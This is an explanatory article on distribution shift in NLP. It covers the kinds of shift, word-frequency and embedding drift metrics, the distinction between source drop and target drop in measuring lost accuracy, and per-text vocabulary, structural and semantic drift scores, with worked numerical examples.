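# Distribution shift in NLP: measuring how text changes and predicting when accuracy falls

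## How text can change without accuracy changing, and the reverse

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it processes later. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, the data are texts. These change as slang ages, products come and go, and a company that used to receive long emails starts to receive two-line comments. The model's parameters stay the same after training. Some of these changes make its answers wrong, while others have no effect on its accuracy.

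The simplest model for studying this is a text classifier, a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. In sentiment classification of product reviews, a standard test case, the text is a review and the label is "positive" or "negative". Customers supply the correct labels when they leave star ratings. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) counted Amazon reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. The classifier learns from labelled reviews, called the source data, and is then applied to the target data. The target data often have no labels, as when a customer complains by email and leaves no star rating. A domain is a body of text that researchers treat as one distribution, such as all reviews of kitchen appliances or all reviews from 2015.

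### The kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that a review drawn at random has the text x and the label y, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

The first factor, P(x), is how often each text turns up. The second, P(y|x), is how likely each label is given the text. For most reviews, this probability is close to 0 or 1. For "It's fine, I suppose" it is in between, because some people who write that leave four stars and others leave two.

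Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on blender reviews starts to receive guitar reviews. "Warm tone, stays in tune" was rare in the blender reviews and is now common, but it would be praise in either set.

Label shift is a change in the mix of labels, P(y). For example, after a factory ships a bad batch of blenders, the share of negative reviews might rise from one in ten to one in three. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the distribution of texts within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. In the example, there are more angry customers, but they write the way angry customers did before. This kind of shift changes both factors in the equation above. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so when negative reviews become more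 common, "It's fine, I suppose" is more likely than before to come from a disappointed buyer.

In concept shift, which many authors call "concept drift", the relation between text and label changes, so the same text has a different correct label. "These speakers are sick" was once a complaint, but most reviewers now mean it as a compliment. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that P(y|x) can change whether or not P(x) does, though they also use the term for the arrival of new classes, which is a separate problem.

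Holzinger and Colletti (2026) observe in *Drift Happens* that real data seldom show only one kind of shift. A new slang word changes which texts people write, and if it displaces an older sense, it also changes what some of those texts mean.

### Two invented cases

A shop trains its classifier on blender reviews such as "Excellent blender, crushes ice in seconds" and "Terrible motor, burnt out in a week". The shop then starts selling musical instruments, and the reviews become "Excellent guitar, holds its tuning all night" and "Terrible pickups, they buzz at any volume". Nearly every noun and verb is new, but a classifier that relies on "excellent" and "terrible" still labels every review correctly.

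A classifier can become less accurate even when the wording and literal meaning of the text stay the same. For example, "The battery lasts six hours" is praise in a 2008 laptop review but a complaint in a 2024 one, because buyers have come to expect longer battery life. A classifier trained on reviews from 2008 labels the sentence positive in both years, which is wrong for 2024.

A good sentiment classifier can stay almost as accurate when the subject matter changes a lot. Chang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of 43 Amazon product categories and tested each one on the other categories. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.04 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.02. When they split the reviews by year instead and tested on later years, it fell by an average of 0.20 points. In many of their tests, which also covered a second task, accuracy rose on the unfamiliar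 text.

Evidence that accuracy can change while the text stays the same comes mostly from studies of single words. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, estimated the sentiment of thousands of words in 250 communities on the forum Reddit and in 150 years of American English. "Soft" was positive in a community about women's perspectives and negative in one about sports. Over the 150 years, "terrific" went from strongly negative to positive, and more than 5 per cent of sentiment-bearing words completely reversed their sentiment. These are an algorithm's estimates, and they cover a far longer period than any classifier stays in use, so they are evidence that such reversals happen but little evidence of how often a deployed system would encounter them. The correct answers to factual questions can change much faster. The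 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example "Which team does Messi play for?", to which a model trained before 2023 may still answer Paris Saint-Germain rather than Inter Miami.

### Why unlabelled text cannot reveal concept shift

A drift metric is a formula that measures how much a target body of text differs from a source body of text. If it uses only unlabelled text, its result depends only on P(x) in each. It therefore cannot detect a change in P(y|x) when P(x) stays the same, for example if people write the same battery reviews but give them different star ratings. Adding the classifier's predictions or confidence scores does not help, because those are also computed from x.

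In a test on 1.37 million loan records, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) changed the relation between applicants and outcomes but left the applicants' data alone. It recorded four label-free monitors: the distribution of the model's scores, drift in the input features, the entropy of the model's predictions and the distribution of its confidence. None of the four changed at all in any time window. The records are tables of numbers, not text, but the result would be the same for reviews because none of these monitors uses the outcomes.

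Garg and colleagues prove a more general result. If we know the full source distribution, including labels, and the full distribution of unlabelled target text, but assume nothing else, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if these distributions allow just one P(y|x) for the target. In general they allow many. Every method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled text therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, about the kind of shift.

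The assumption matters even when nobody suspects concept shift. Suppose a crude classifier calls a review positive if it contains the word "great" and negative otherwise. In the source, half the reviews are positive. "Great" occurs in 90 per cent of the positive reviews and, sometimes as sarcasm, in 30 per cent of the negative ones. It therefore occurs in 60 per cent of all reviews, and the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time. In the target, "great" occurs in only 45 per cent of reviews, and the accuracy we predict there depends on what we assume about the shift.

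If the cause is label shift, the share of positive reviews must have fallen to a quarter, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. Accuracy is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7, or 75 per cent, a fall of five points. If the cause is covariate shift, fewer reviews contain "great", but those that do are still positive 75 per cent of the time, and those that don't are still negative 87.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy is then 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.875, or about 82 per cent, a rise of two points. The unlabelled reviews are consistent with both causes, so they can't be used on their own to tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

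Someone who is sure of covariate shift can estimate accuracy on the target by giving each labelled source example the weight P_target(x)/P_source(x) and computing accuracy on the weighted set. Texts that are more common in the target than in the source then count for more. This works only if every text that occurs in the target could also have occurred in the source, which is a demanding condition for language. Almost no review longer than a few words appears twice, so in practice the weights have to come from some summary of the text, and the choice of summary is one more assumption.

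Concept shift can sometimes be detected in unlabelled text, because a word that changes its sentiment usually starts to appear in different contexts too. Hamilton and colleagues found their reversals of sentiment this way. "Lean" began to occur in the same contexts as "muscular" and less often in those of "weak", so P(x) changed along with P(y|x). To infer sentiment from this change, they also needed a few seed words, such as "good" and "horrible", whose sentiment they assumed was constant over the whole period. A metric cannot detect concept shift from unlabelled text if the contexts stay the same.

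### Measuring the difference between two bodies of text

The oldest drift metrics compare word frequencies. Dividing each word's count in a body of text by the total number of words gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary, which ignores word order. P and Q denote the distributions for the two texts being compared.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of P's words to someone who expects Q. The surprise of a word w is −log₂ Q(w), measured in bits, so a word that Q makes rare counts for a lot:

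H(P, Q) = −Σ P(w) log₂ Q(w)

Cross-entropy is not zero when the two distributions are equal, because varied text is hard to predict even for someone with the right expectations. The Kullback-Leibler divergence subtracts that part and leaves only the extra surprise that comes from expecting the wrong distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P, P) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w)/Q(w)]

It is zero when P and Q agree. It has two awkward features. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are generally different numbers, and the sum becomes infinite as soon as P contains a word that Q lacks, which between two real collections of reviews is nearly always. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

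JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that share no word.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can be calculated by hand for a vocabulary of three words, "excellent", "blender" and "guitar". Their probabilities are P = (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the source and Q = (0.5, 0, 0.5) in the target, and the average is M = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). For P, "excellent" contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0, "blender" contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, and "guitar" contributes nothing because its probability in P is 0. So KL(P‖M) = 0.5. By symmetry, KL(Q‖M) is also 0.5, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

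That 0.5-bit divergence doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, since "excellent" still appears. If the three words were instead "guitar", "excellent" and "sick", with the same frequencies, the source would praise guitars with "excellent" and the target with "sick", which the classifier may have learned as an insult. The divergence would still be 0.5 bits, because the formula weights words by frequency, whereas the classifier weights them by how strongly they indicate the label.

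Newer metrics compare embeddings. An embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, that a model uses to represent a word or a text. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. Older methods assign each word one vector, while current language models compute a new one for each occurrence, so "sick" gets a different vector next to "flu" than next to "bass line". The usual measure of difference is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

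Fine-tuning means further training a model, already trained on a large amount of general text, on labelled examples of one task. Chang and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as their classifiers. Fine-tuning changes the model's embeddings as well as its answers, so it can change the measured distance between two reviews. A metric that uses the embeddings from before fine-tuning needs only the texts and a public model, whereas one that uses the embeddings from after needs access to the deployed classifier's internals.

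Researchers often judge a drift metric by whether it ranks domains in the same order as their loss of accuracy. They can measure the agreement with a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four target domains rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by drift and 2, 1, 3, 4 by lost accuracy. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 4/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Because rank correlation ignores the sizes of the gaps, a metric can score 1 without indicating whether the loss is one point or twenty.

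### The question for the evidence

How well a change in text predicts a fall in performance depends on the metric used to measure the change. Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested how closely twelve metrics correlated with the fall in performance when models were moved to new domains. In sentiment analysis, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies had a correlation of 0.709 with the fall, while the cosine distance between embeddings had almost none (−0.012). They assumed covariate shift throughout, because checking for other kinds of shift would have required labels from the target domain.

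How much accuracy falls also depends on the model. Holzinger and Colletti trained a range of models to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews between 2014 and 2023 and tested them on the years after their training data ended. They measured squared error in stars, giving each rating equal weight. This error rose most, by 0.128, for a recurrent network (a type that processes text word by word), and least, by 0.043, for a model built on the pretrained language model DeBERTa-v3. Both models received the same reviews, so any metric computed from the reviews alone would have been the same for both, even though the recurrent network's error rose about three times as much.

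Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, divide shifts into those that degrade a model and those that do not, and want an alarm only for the first kind. Drift metrics measure change in vocabulary, grammar or meaning. Someone who monitors them in place of accuracy assumes that the change they measure is the change that does harm, so each metric has to be tested to see whether more measured drift means more errors.

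## Deciding what counts as a loss of performance

To test whether more drift means more errors, a researcher has to decide which baseline score to use. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores 90 per cent on blender reviews, its source domain, and 75 per cent on guitar reviews, a loss of 15 points. But guitar reviews may be harder for any model to classify, perhaps because they contain more sarcasm, and a classifier trained on them might also score 75. The loss measured against that classifier would be zero, and the 15-point drop would not come from training on the wrong domain. A drift metric can predict one of these losses well and the other badly, so researchers need to choose the loss before they judge the metric.

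### Source drop, target drop and in-domain difference

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, start from three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain. ST is the score of the same model on the target domain. TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain. Three differences follow:

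- Source drop: SD = SS − ST
- Target drop: TD = TT − ST
- In-domain difference: IDD = SS − TT

Subtracting TT and adding it back in the first formula shows how they are related:

SD = SS − ST = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST) = IDD + TD

The target drop is the performance a model loses on the target domain by training on the source domain instead of the target. The in-domain difference is how much harder the target is than the source for models trained on the domain they are tested on. The source drop is the sum of the two.

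In Calderon and colleagues' example, a model scores 90 on its source domain and 75 on each of two new domains. Locally trained models score 80 on the first new domain and 70 on the second. The source drop is 15 in both cases. On the first domain the target drop is 5, so 10 of the 15 points come from the domain being harder, and training on local data could recover the other 5. On the second domain the target drop is −5 because the source-trained model scores higher than the local one. That can happen when the source has more training data or cleaner labels.

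The signs of the two drops give four scenarios:

| | Target drop above 0 | Target drop below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source drop above 0 | Classic challenge | Observed challenge |
| Source drop below 0 | Unobserved challenge | No challenge |

In the classic case, the model scores lower on the target domain than on its source domain, and lower than a model trained on the target domain would. In the observed case, the score falls only because the target domain is harder. The unobserved case is the easiest to miss because the score rises. The target domain is easier, but a model trained on it would score even higher. In the last case, there is no loss by either standard.

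Which drop matters depends on the decision. Someone who has promised a client 90 per cent accuracy needs the source drop, because the client gets 75 per cent whatever caused the fall. The target drop is more useful for deciding whether to pay for labelled guitar reviews, because it estimates how much accuracy would improve after retraining on them.

### The same pair of domains in both directions

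*What Transfers Under Source Shift?* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that let us calculate all three differences. The task is to sort passages about climate risk into four categories, such as "governance" and "strategy". The passages come from two collections, one of long, discursive passages from companies' annual and sustainability reports and the other of short example disclosures. In one method, a language model's prompt includes labelled examples, chosen because they share words with the passage it has to classify. These examples come from either the same collection as the passage or the other one.

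The score is macro-F1. F1 combines, for one category, the share of the model's picks that are right and the share of true cases that it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average over categories, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over four models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the results give the following drops, rounded after subtraction:

| Examples from → tested on | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
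|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports → short disclosures | 63.9 | 70.6 | 76.7 | −6.7 | −12.8 | 6.1 |
| Short disclosures → reports | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 18.0 | 12.8 | 5.1 |

Source drop makes the first move look like an improvement and the second like a serious failure. Target drop shows that using examples from the wrong collection lowers performance by five or six points in both moves. The first row is an unobserved challenge. The test sets contain only 123 short disclosures and 320 report passages, so the one-point difference between the two target drops is too small to interpret.

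Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the two collections using the proxy A-distance, which is based on how well a classifier can tell them apart and runs from 0 to 2. The distance was about 1.25. Because it is the same in both directions, it could be a reasonable guide to the target drops, which are similar (6.1 and 5.1), but it cannot predict both source drops, which are very different (−6.7 and 18.0).

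The average source drop and the average target drop in the table are both 5.6 points. The two averages are always equal when researchers test every pair of domains in both directions. Swapping source and target reverses the sign of the in-domain difference, so it averages to zero over all pairs. The average fall of 1.04 points that Chang and colleagues found between Amazon product categories is therefore both the average source drop and the average target drop, though the two drops may differ widely for any one pair of categories.

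Deployed models are mostly trained on older text and applied to newer text, so differences in difficulty between the two don't cancel out as they would in an average over both directions. Chang and colleagues' average fall of 0.20 points on later years could be a larger target drop partly offset by reviews that became easier to classify.

### The study of 14,000 shifts

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks, including classification, question answering and text generation, each with several domains. They tested 21 models on more than 14,000 shifts, counting each combination of model, source domain and target domain as one shift. Some models were fine-tuned on the source domain. The others were few-shot large language models, which receive a handful of labelled source examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters.

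The size of the loss depended heavily on the task. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, which deals with opinions about individual features such as a laptop's screen or a restaurant's service, large models lost about 22 to 24 points on average. In question answering, the average loss was under 1 point. One likely reason is that the features people comment on change almost completely from one kind of product to another.

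Results from a later dataset for the same kind of task fit that explanation. *M-ABSA* (2025) reports how well models trained on one domain performed on others, in English and Chinese. On hotel reviews, models trained on hotel reviews did best, followed by those trained on restaurant reviews, and those trained on phone reviews came last. All of these scores are for the same target domain, so differences in difficulty between domains cannot explain the order.

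Fine-tuned models scored higher in their own domain, but few-shot models often outperformed them on unfamiliar ones. Calderon and colleagues also found that a large source drop often occurred because the new domain was harder, with little or no loss compared with a model trained on that domain. A 20-point source drop may therefore reflect a difficult test set rather than a fragile model.

The first version of *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* dates from May 2023, so the sizes of these drops were measured on an earlier generation of models. The relation between the three differences holds for any model because it is arithmetic.

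### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two language models on social-media datasets in five languages to label texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, and tested each fine-tuned version on every dataset. The average target drop, which is how far a version trained on a different dataset scored below one trained on the test dataset, was 16.3 macro-F1 points for the first model and 9.5 for the second. The measurements are recent, but both models build on XLM-R, an encoder from 2019.

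Their scores show how large the in-domain difference can be. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the first model scored 82.0 on a set of Spanish tweets and 51.2 on a set of German Facebook posts. Versions trained on other datasets averaged 67.8 on the tweets and 40.8 on the posts. Moving from the tweets to the posts would typically produce a source drop of about 41 points, of which 31 are in-domain difference and 10 are target drop. In the opposite direction, the score would rise by about 17 points despite a target drop of 14.

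Much of this "difficulty" comes from how the test is scored. The German test set contains only one text labelled "fear". None of the locally trained models recognised it, so their F1 for fear was 0 and their average F1 over the four emotions could not exceed 75. On the other three emotions, the first model scored 68. Label shift can therefore produce a large source drop even if the model handles each kind of text as well as before.

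The target drop also combines the effects of several causes. The ten datasets come from different platforms, and their annotators followed different guidelines, which can add concept shift. The Amazon categories shared one website and one rule for turning stars into labels, which may partly explain why the losses there were so much smaller.

Piccolo and colleagues found that the best alternative source for a dataset was often the same collection in another language. For the German Facebook posts, for instance, it could be the French ones. French and German share few words, so a metric based on word frequencies would rate the two sets as very far apart. The result suggests that similar content and labelling rules can matter more than shared vocabulary, at least for models trained on many languages.

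A model that receives only instructions, with no training on the task and no examples, has no source domain in this sense. Its ST and TT are the same number, so its target drop is zero by definition and any source drop is entirely in-domain difference. Piccolo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna this way, with the same instructions for every dataset. It scored 85.4 on German posts from Reddit and 50.2 on German posts from Facebook. A company that tested it on the Reddit posts and deployed it on the Facebook posts would see its score fall by 35 points, even though the model had not been trained on the wrong data.

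The target drop returns when the prompt contains examples. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) asked models to decide which of two genres a text belonged to, such as news or review. They kept the test texts fixed and changed only the topic of the examples in the prompt. GPT-4o was right 90.4 per cent of the time when the examples were on the same topic as the test texts and 68.8 per cent when they were on unrelated topics, a target drop of 21.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 75.6 per cent.

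Roussinov and colleagues chose their unrelated examples from the texts furthest from the topic, so the shift was extreme. Detailed instructions to judge by style and purpose and ignore the topic raised accuracy with these examples to 76.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 82.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the loss therefore came from the models treating the topic of the examples as a clue to genre. Newer models have since replaced both, but the loss is still a reason not to assume that few-shot models are robust in general.

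A target drop of zero can also mean that even examples on the right topic did not help the model. This happened with GPT-3.5 in a second task, telling human writing from machine-generated text, where it scored 64.8 per cent with either set of examples. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Whether word frequencies predict either drop

Calderon and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between domains and checked how closely it correlated with each drop. The results for fine-tuned models in two of the tasks were:

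| Task | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Natural language inference | 0.02 | 0.16 |

In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, which may be why word counts predict the loss so poorly. For few-shot models, the correlations were near zero in almost every task. A model can learn little about a domain's vocabulary from a few examples in a prompt, so a change of vocabulary may reduce its performance only slightly.

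In sentiment analysis, how useful the divergence looks depends on the choice of loss. It looks like a useful guide to the target drop, with a correlation of 0.73, but a rather weak guide to the source drop, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of the reason is that the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays the same when source and target are swapped, while the in-domain difference changes sign. If researchers test each pair in both directions, the covariance between the two is therefore exactly zero. The divergence can then correlate with the source drop only through the target drop, and the in-domain difference acts as noise.

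For linear correlations, the correlation with the source drop equals the correlation with the target drop multiplied by the ratio of the target drop's standard deviation to the source drop's. If the correlations were 0.43 with the source drop and 0.73 with the target drop, the standard deviation of source drops would be about 1.7 times that of target drops.

Calderon and colleagues point out that earlier studies of divergence tried to predict only the source drop. The correlation of 0.709 that Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found, in a study of 130 scenarios, is with a loss of this kind. Such correlations are hard to interpret because the source drop also depends on how difficult the target is. A metric that measures harmful change well may still have a low correlation if differences in difficulty swamp the effect, and a high correlation may reflect difficulty alone. If every test starts from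 the same source, for example, SS is constant, and ranking targets by source drop is the same as ranking them by how badly the model scores. A metric could do well on that ranking just by giving high values to long or varied texts, without comparing the target with the source at all. Cross-entropy might do well for this reason, since it tends to be higher for varied text.

Reporting both drops would separate these cases, but predicting the target drop well does not give the accuracy of a deployed model. That accuracy is ST, which equals both SS − SD and TT − TD. The team running the model knows SS from its own tests but does not know TT, because it has no model trained on the new text. To estimate accuracy, it has to predict the source drop, including the part that comes from difficulty, and a symmetric distance does not help predict that part.

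### The need for labelled target data

The target drop is hard to use in practice because it requires many labels from the target domain. A small labelled sample is enough to estimate ST, but TT requires enough labelled text to train a second model. A team with that much labelled text would probably deploy the second model instead of the first.

Calderon and colleagues answer that the target drop should complement the source drop, not replace it, and they built their benchmark so that researchers could measure both. This works well for validating a metric, because researchers do that on labelled datasets anyway. Someone who later applies the metric to unlabelled text can rely on their results without training a second model. But it doesn't help a team that wants to know the target drop for its own new data.

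An earlier benchmark, *WILDS* (2020), faced the same difficulty. It argued that a fair baseline must use the same test data as the shifted model, using the example of photographs of wheat fields. Wheat heads are harder to detect where they grow close together. If they grow closer together in the North American photographs, a model trained in Europe might do badly there even if the change of continent did it no harm. But none of the ten *WILDS* datasets allowed a model to be trained purely on target data, because most of the labelled data came from the source.

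One way to measure the loss is to replace some of the source training data with target data, keep the total about the same, and test on the rest of the target data. On the wheat photographs, a model trained on this mixture scored 63.3, while one trained only on the source scored 49.6. The target photographs, from North America, were therefore not too hard to learn, and the 13.7-point gap was a real loss caused by the shift. This method may underestimate the loss, because the mixed model has to fit both domains at once.

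*WILDS* does use the source baseline in some cases. One of its datasets tests code completion on many public repositories, divided at random between training and testing. With so many repositories, neither group is likely to be much harder than the other, so the in-domain difference should be close to zero and the source drop of 7.5 points is a fair estimate of the target drop. A company that moves from blender reviews to guitar reviews has only one domain on each side, so it cannot assume that the two are about equally hard.

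Even with plenty of target labels, the two models need training sets of similar size. The first of Piccolo and colleagues' models had its largest target drop, 26 points, on the GoEmotions dataset. GoEmotions has 24,802 training texts, while none of the other datasets has more than 4,257. The local model was therefore trained on at least five times as many examples as any model it was compared with, so some of the drop probably reflects the amount of training data rather than the difference between the domains.

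## Measuring vocabulary, structural and semantic drift in a single text

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two domains summarizes thousands of texts in one number. A deployed classifier usually receives texts one at a time, and the people who run it may want to know whether and how a new text differs from the training data. Chang and colleagues proposed three scores that each compare a single text with the whole training set. Vocabulary drift depends on the text's content words, structural drift on its grammatical patterns, and semantic drift on the senses of its words.

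Three separate scores are useful because a model may tolerate one kind of change and not another, a difference that a single score would hide. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025), which discusses the same division, gives the example of a model that performs much worse with new vocabulary but is less sensitive to new syntax.

### Vocabulary drift

Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections, which carry most of a text's subject matter. The rest are function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", which mainly serve the grammar. The calculation has three steps:

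1. Label every word in the training data and in the new text with its part of speech, and keep only the content words. Chang and colleagues did this with spaCy, a free software library, and also dropped its "stop words", a fixed list of very common words.
2. Divide the number of times each content word occurs in the training data by the total number of content words there. This gives its frequency, P_train(w).
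3. Take the negative logarithm of the training frequency of each of the n content words in the new text, and average the results.

Vocabulary drift = −(1/n) Σ ln P_train(w)

This is a cross-entropy, with the new text's word frequencies as P and the training frequencies as Q. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Chang and colleagues print this formula and the one for structural drift without the minus sign that cross-entropy needs, so the printed versions give negative numbers that fall as the text becomes more unusual.

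Suppose a shop trained its classifier on laptop reviews and now receives a book review. With invented training frequencies, the scores are:

| Text | Content words and frequencies | −ln of each | Vocabulary drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The screen is great" | screen 0.01, great 0.04 | 4.61, 3.22 | 3.91 nats |
| "The prose is gritty" | prose 0.0002, gritty 0.0001 | 8.52, 9.21 | 8.86 nats |

A text would score 3.91 if each of its content words made up one in 50 content words in the training data, and 8.86 if each made up about one in 7,000. Even an ordinary laptop review has a cross-entropy well above zero, so its score means little without the scores of other laptop reviews that were not in the training data for comparison.

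Dropping function words keeps grammar from affecting the vocabulary drift score. Chang and colleagues give the pair "The student ate the sandwich" and "A sandwich was eaten by a student", which differ in structure but have nearly the same content words. However, this also removes "not", so "The screen is great" and "The screen is not great" have the same vocabulary drift, even though the second is a complaint.

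The score also doesn't account for similarity of meaning, so "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" are far apart. Chang and colleagues wanted this because a change of wording often affects models even when the meaning stays the same. But like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the score doesn't account for how strongly a word indicates the label, so "prose" adds almost as much to the book review's score as "gritty".

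### Structural drift

The second score replaces each word with its part-of-speech tag and measures how surprising the sequence of tags is. A 5-gram model predicts each tag from the four before it. To build one, count how often each run of four tags occurs in the training data and how often each possible tag comes next. The score for a text of m tokens (words and punctuation marks) is then:

Structural drift = −(1/m) Σ ln P_train(tag | the four tags before it)

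The first few tags have fewer than four predecessors, so Chang and colleagues filled the gap with markers for the start of the text.

"The screen is great" and "The prose is gritty" have the same tags: determiner, noun, auxiliary, adjective. With invented probabilities, the calculation for both is:

| Tag | Tags before it | Probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | (start) | 0.20 | 1.61 |
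| Noun | determiner | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Auxiliary | determiner, noun | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Adjective | determiner, noun, auxiliary | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The average is 1.06 nats for each sentence, although their vocabulary drift differs by almost 5 nats. Sentences with the same vocabulary drift can also differ in structural drift. "Great screen" has the same content words as "The screen is great" and so the same vocabulary drift, but few texts in the training data may start with an adjective. If the probability of starting with an adjective is 0.05 and the probability that a noun follows is 0.5, structural drift rises to 1.84 nats.

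Linguists usually represent sentence structure as a parse tree, which groups words that belong together. Chang and colleagues rejected an existing measure that compares the trees of all pairs of sentences because it is slow even on fairly small datasets. Counting tags is much quicker but loses some of the structure. "I returned the phone with the small screen" and "I returned the phone with the original receipt" have identical tags but different trees, because the last four words describe the phone in the first sentence and how the customer returned it in the second. A 5-gram model also cannot connect words more than four places apart, which matters for long sentences.

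### Semantic drift and lexical semantic change

Semantic drift could mean any difference in meaning between two texts. Chang and colleagues measure one part of it, lexical semantic change, in which a word keeps its form but changes its meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates several kinds that linguists distinguish. "Queen" narrowed from any wife or woman to a sovereign or a king's wife, while "moon" widened from the Earth's satellite to include those of other planets. "Board" shifted from a table to the people around it, and "grasp" from holding to understanding. The kind that matters most for sentiment classification is when a word becomes more positive or negative, as "nice" did when its meaning changed from "foolish" to "pleasant".

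Chang and colleagues give the example "That salamander is sick!", which can mean that the animal is ill or that it is very cool. The words and tags are the same in both cases, so the vocabulary and structural scores must be the same too.

The calculation relies on embeddings that depend on context. Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández (2020) had used such embeddings in *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* to detect changes of meaning without help from a dictionary. For each content word in the new text, Chang and colleagues take its embedding from RoBERTa, before any fine-tuning, and compute the cosine distance to the embedding of every occurrence of the same word in the training data. The average of these distances is the word's lexical semantic change, LSC(w). Averaging over the text's content words gives the score:

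Semantic drift = (1/n) Σ LSC(w)

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and "sick" is (1, 0) when it means "ill" and (0, 1) when it means "cool". In the training data, 90% of its uses mean "ill" and the rest mean "cool". If a new review calls a guitar riff "sick", that use has a distance of 1 from 90% of the training uses and 0 from the rest, so LSC("sick") is 0.9. If the review instead used "sick" to mean "ill", LSC("sick") would be 0.1.

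A simpler calculation gives the same result without comparing the word with each training occurrence. The training vectors, each scaled to length 1, have an average of (0.9, 0.1). One minus the dot product of this average with the new vector is 1 − (0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.9. A monitoring system therefore needs to store only one vector per word, however often the word occurs in the training data.

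Comparing "sick" only with other uses of "sick" is meant to keep vocabulary and grammar out of the score. An embedding of the whole text would mix both with meaning. The method also doesn't require a list of each word's senses, which helps because, as Phan-Tat and colleagues point out, the boundaries between senses are rarely sharp.

Semantic drift, like any metric computed from unlabelled text, can detect a new sense of a word only if the surrounding words differ too. For example, "That salamander is sick!" gets the same score whether a customer means an ill pet or a toy they love.

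### Unseen words, wrong tags and short texts

A word that never occurs in the training data has a frequency of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives unseen words a small share of the probability. The size of that share is somewhat arbitrary but can change the score a lot. Suppose the training data contain a million content words, 50,000 of them distinct, and a customer writes "The screen is janky", with "janky" unseen. Adding 1 to every word's count gives the text a vocabulary drift of about 9.3 nats, while adding 0.01 gives 11.5. Skipping the unknown word gives 4.6, which makes the review look almost ordinary. Misspellings such as "excellant" have the same effect as new words.

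The tag model needs smoothing too, since a set of 17 tags allows about 1.4 million five-tag sequences, many of which will never occur in the training data. Smoothing doesn't help with semantic drift, because an unseen word has no earlier uses to compare with and so can't contribute to the average. A newly coined slang word can therefore raise vocabulary drift but not semantic drift.

Errors by the tagger, the program that assigns parts of speech, affect two of the scores. Structural drift is calculated only from tags, and vocabulary drift uses tags to choose the content words. For semantic drift, Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by counting a word as a content word if it has a suitable tag anywhere in a reference collection of English.

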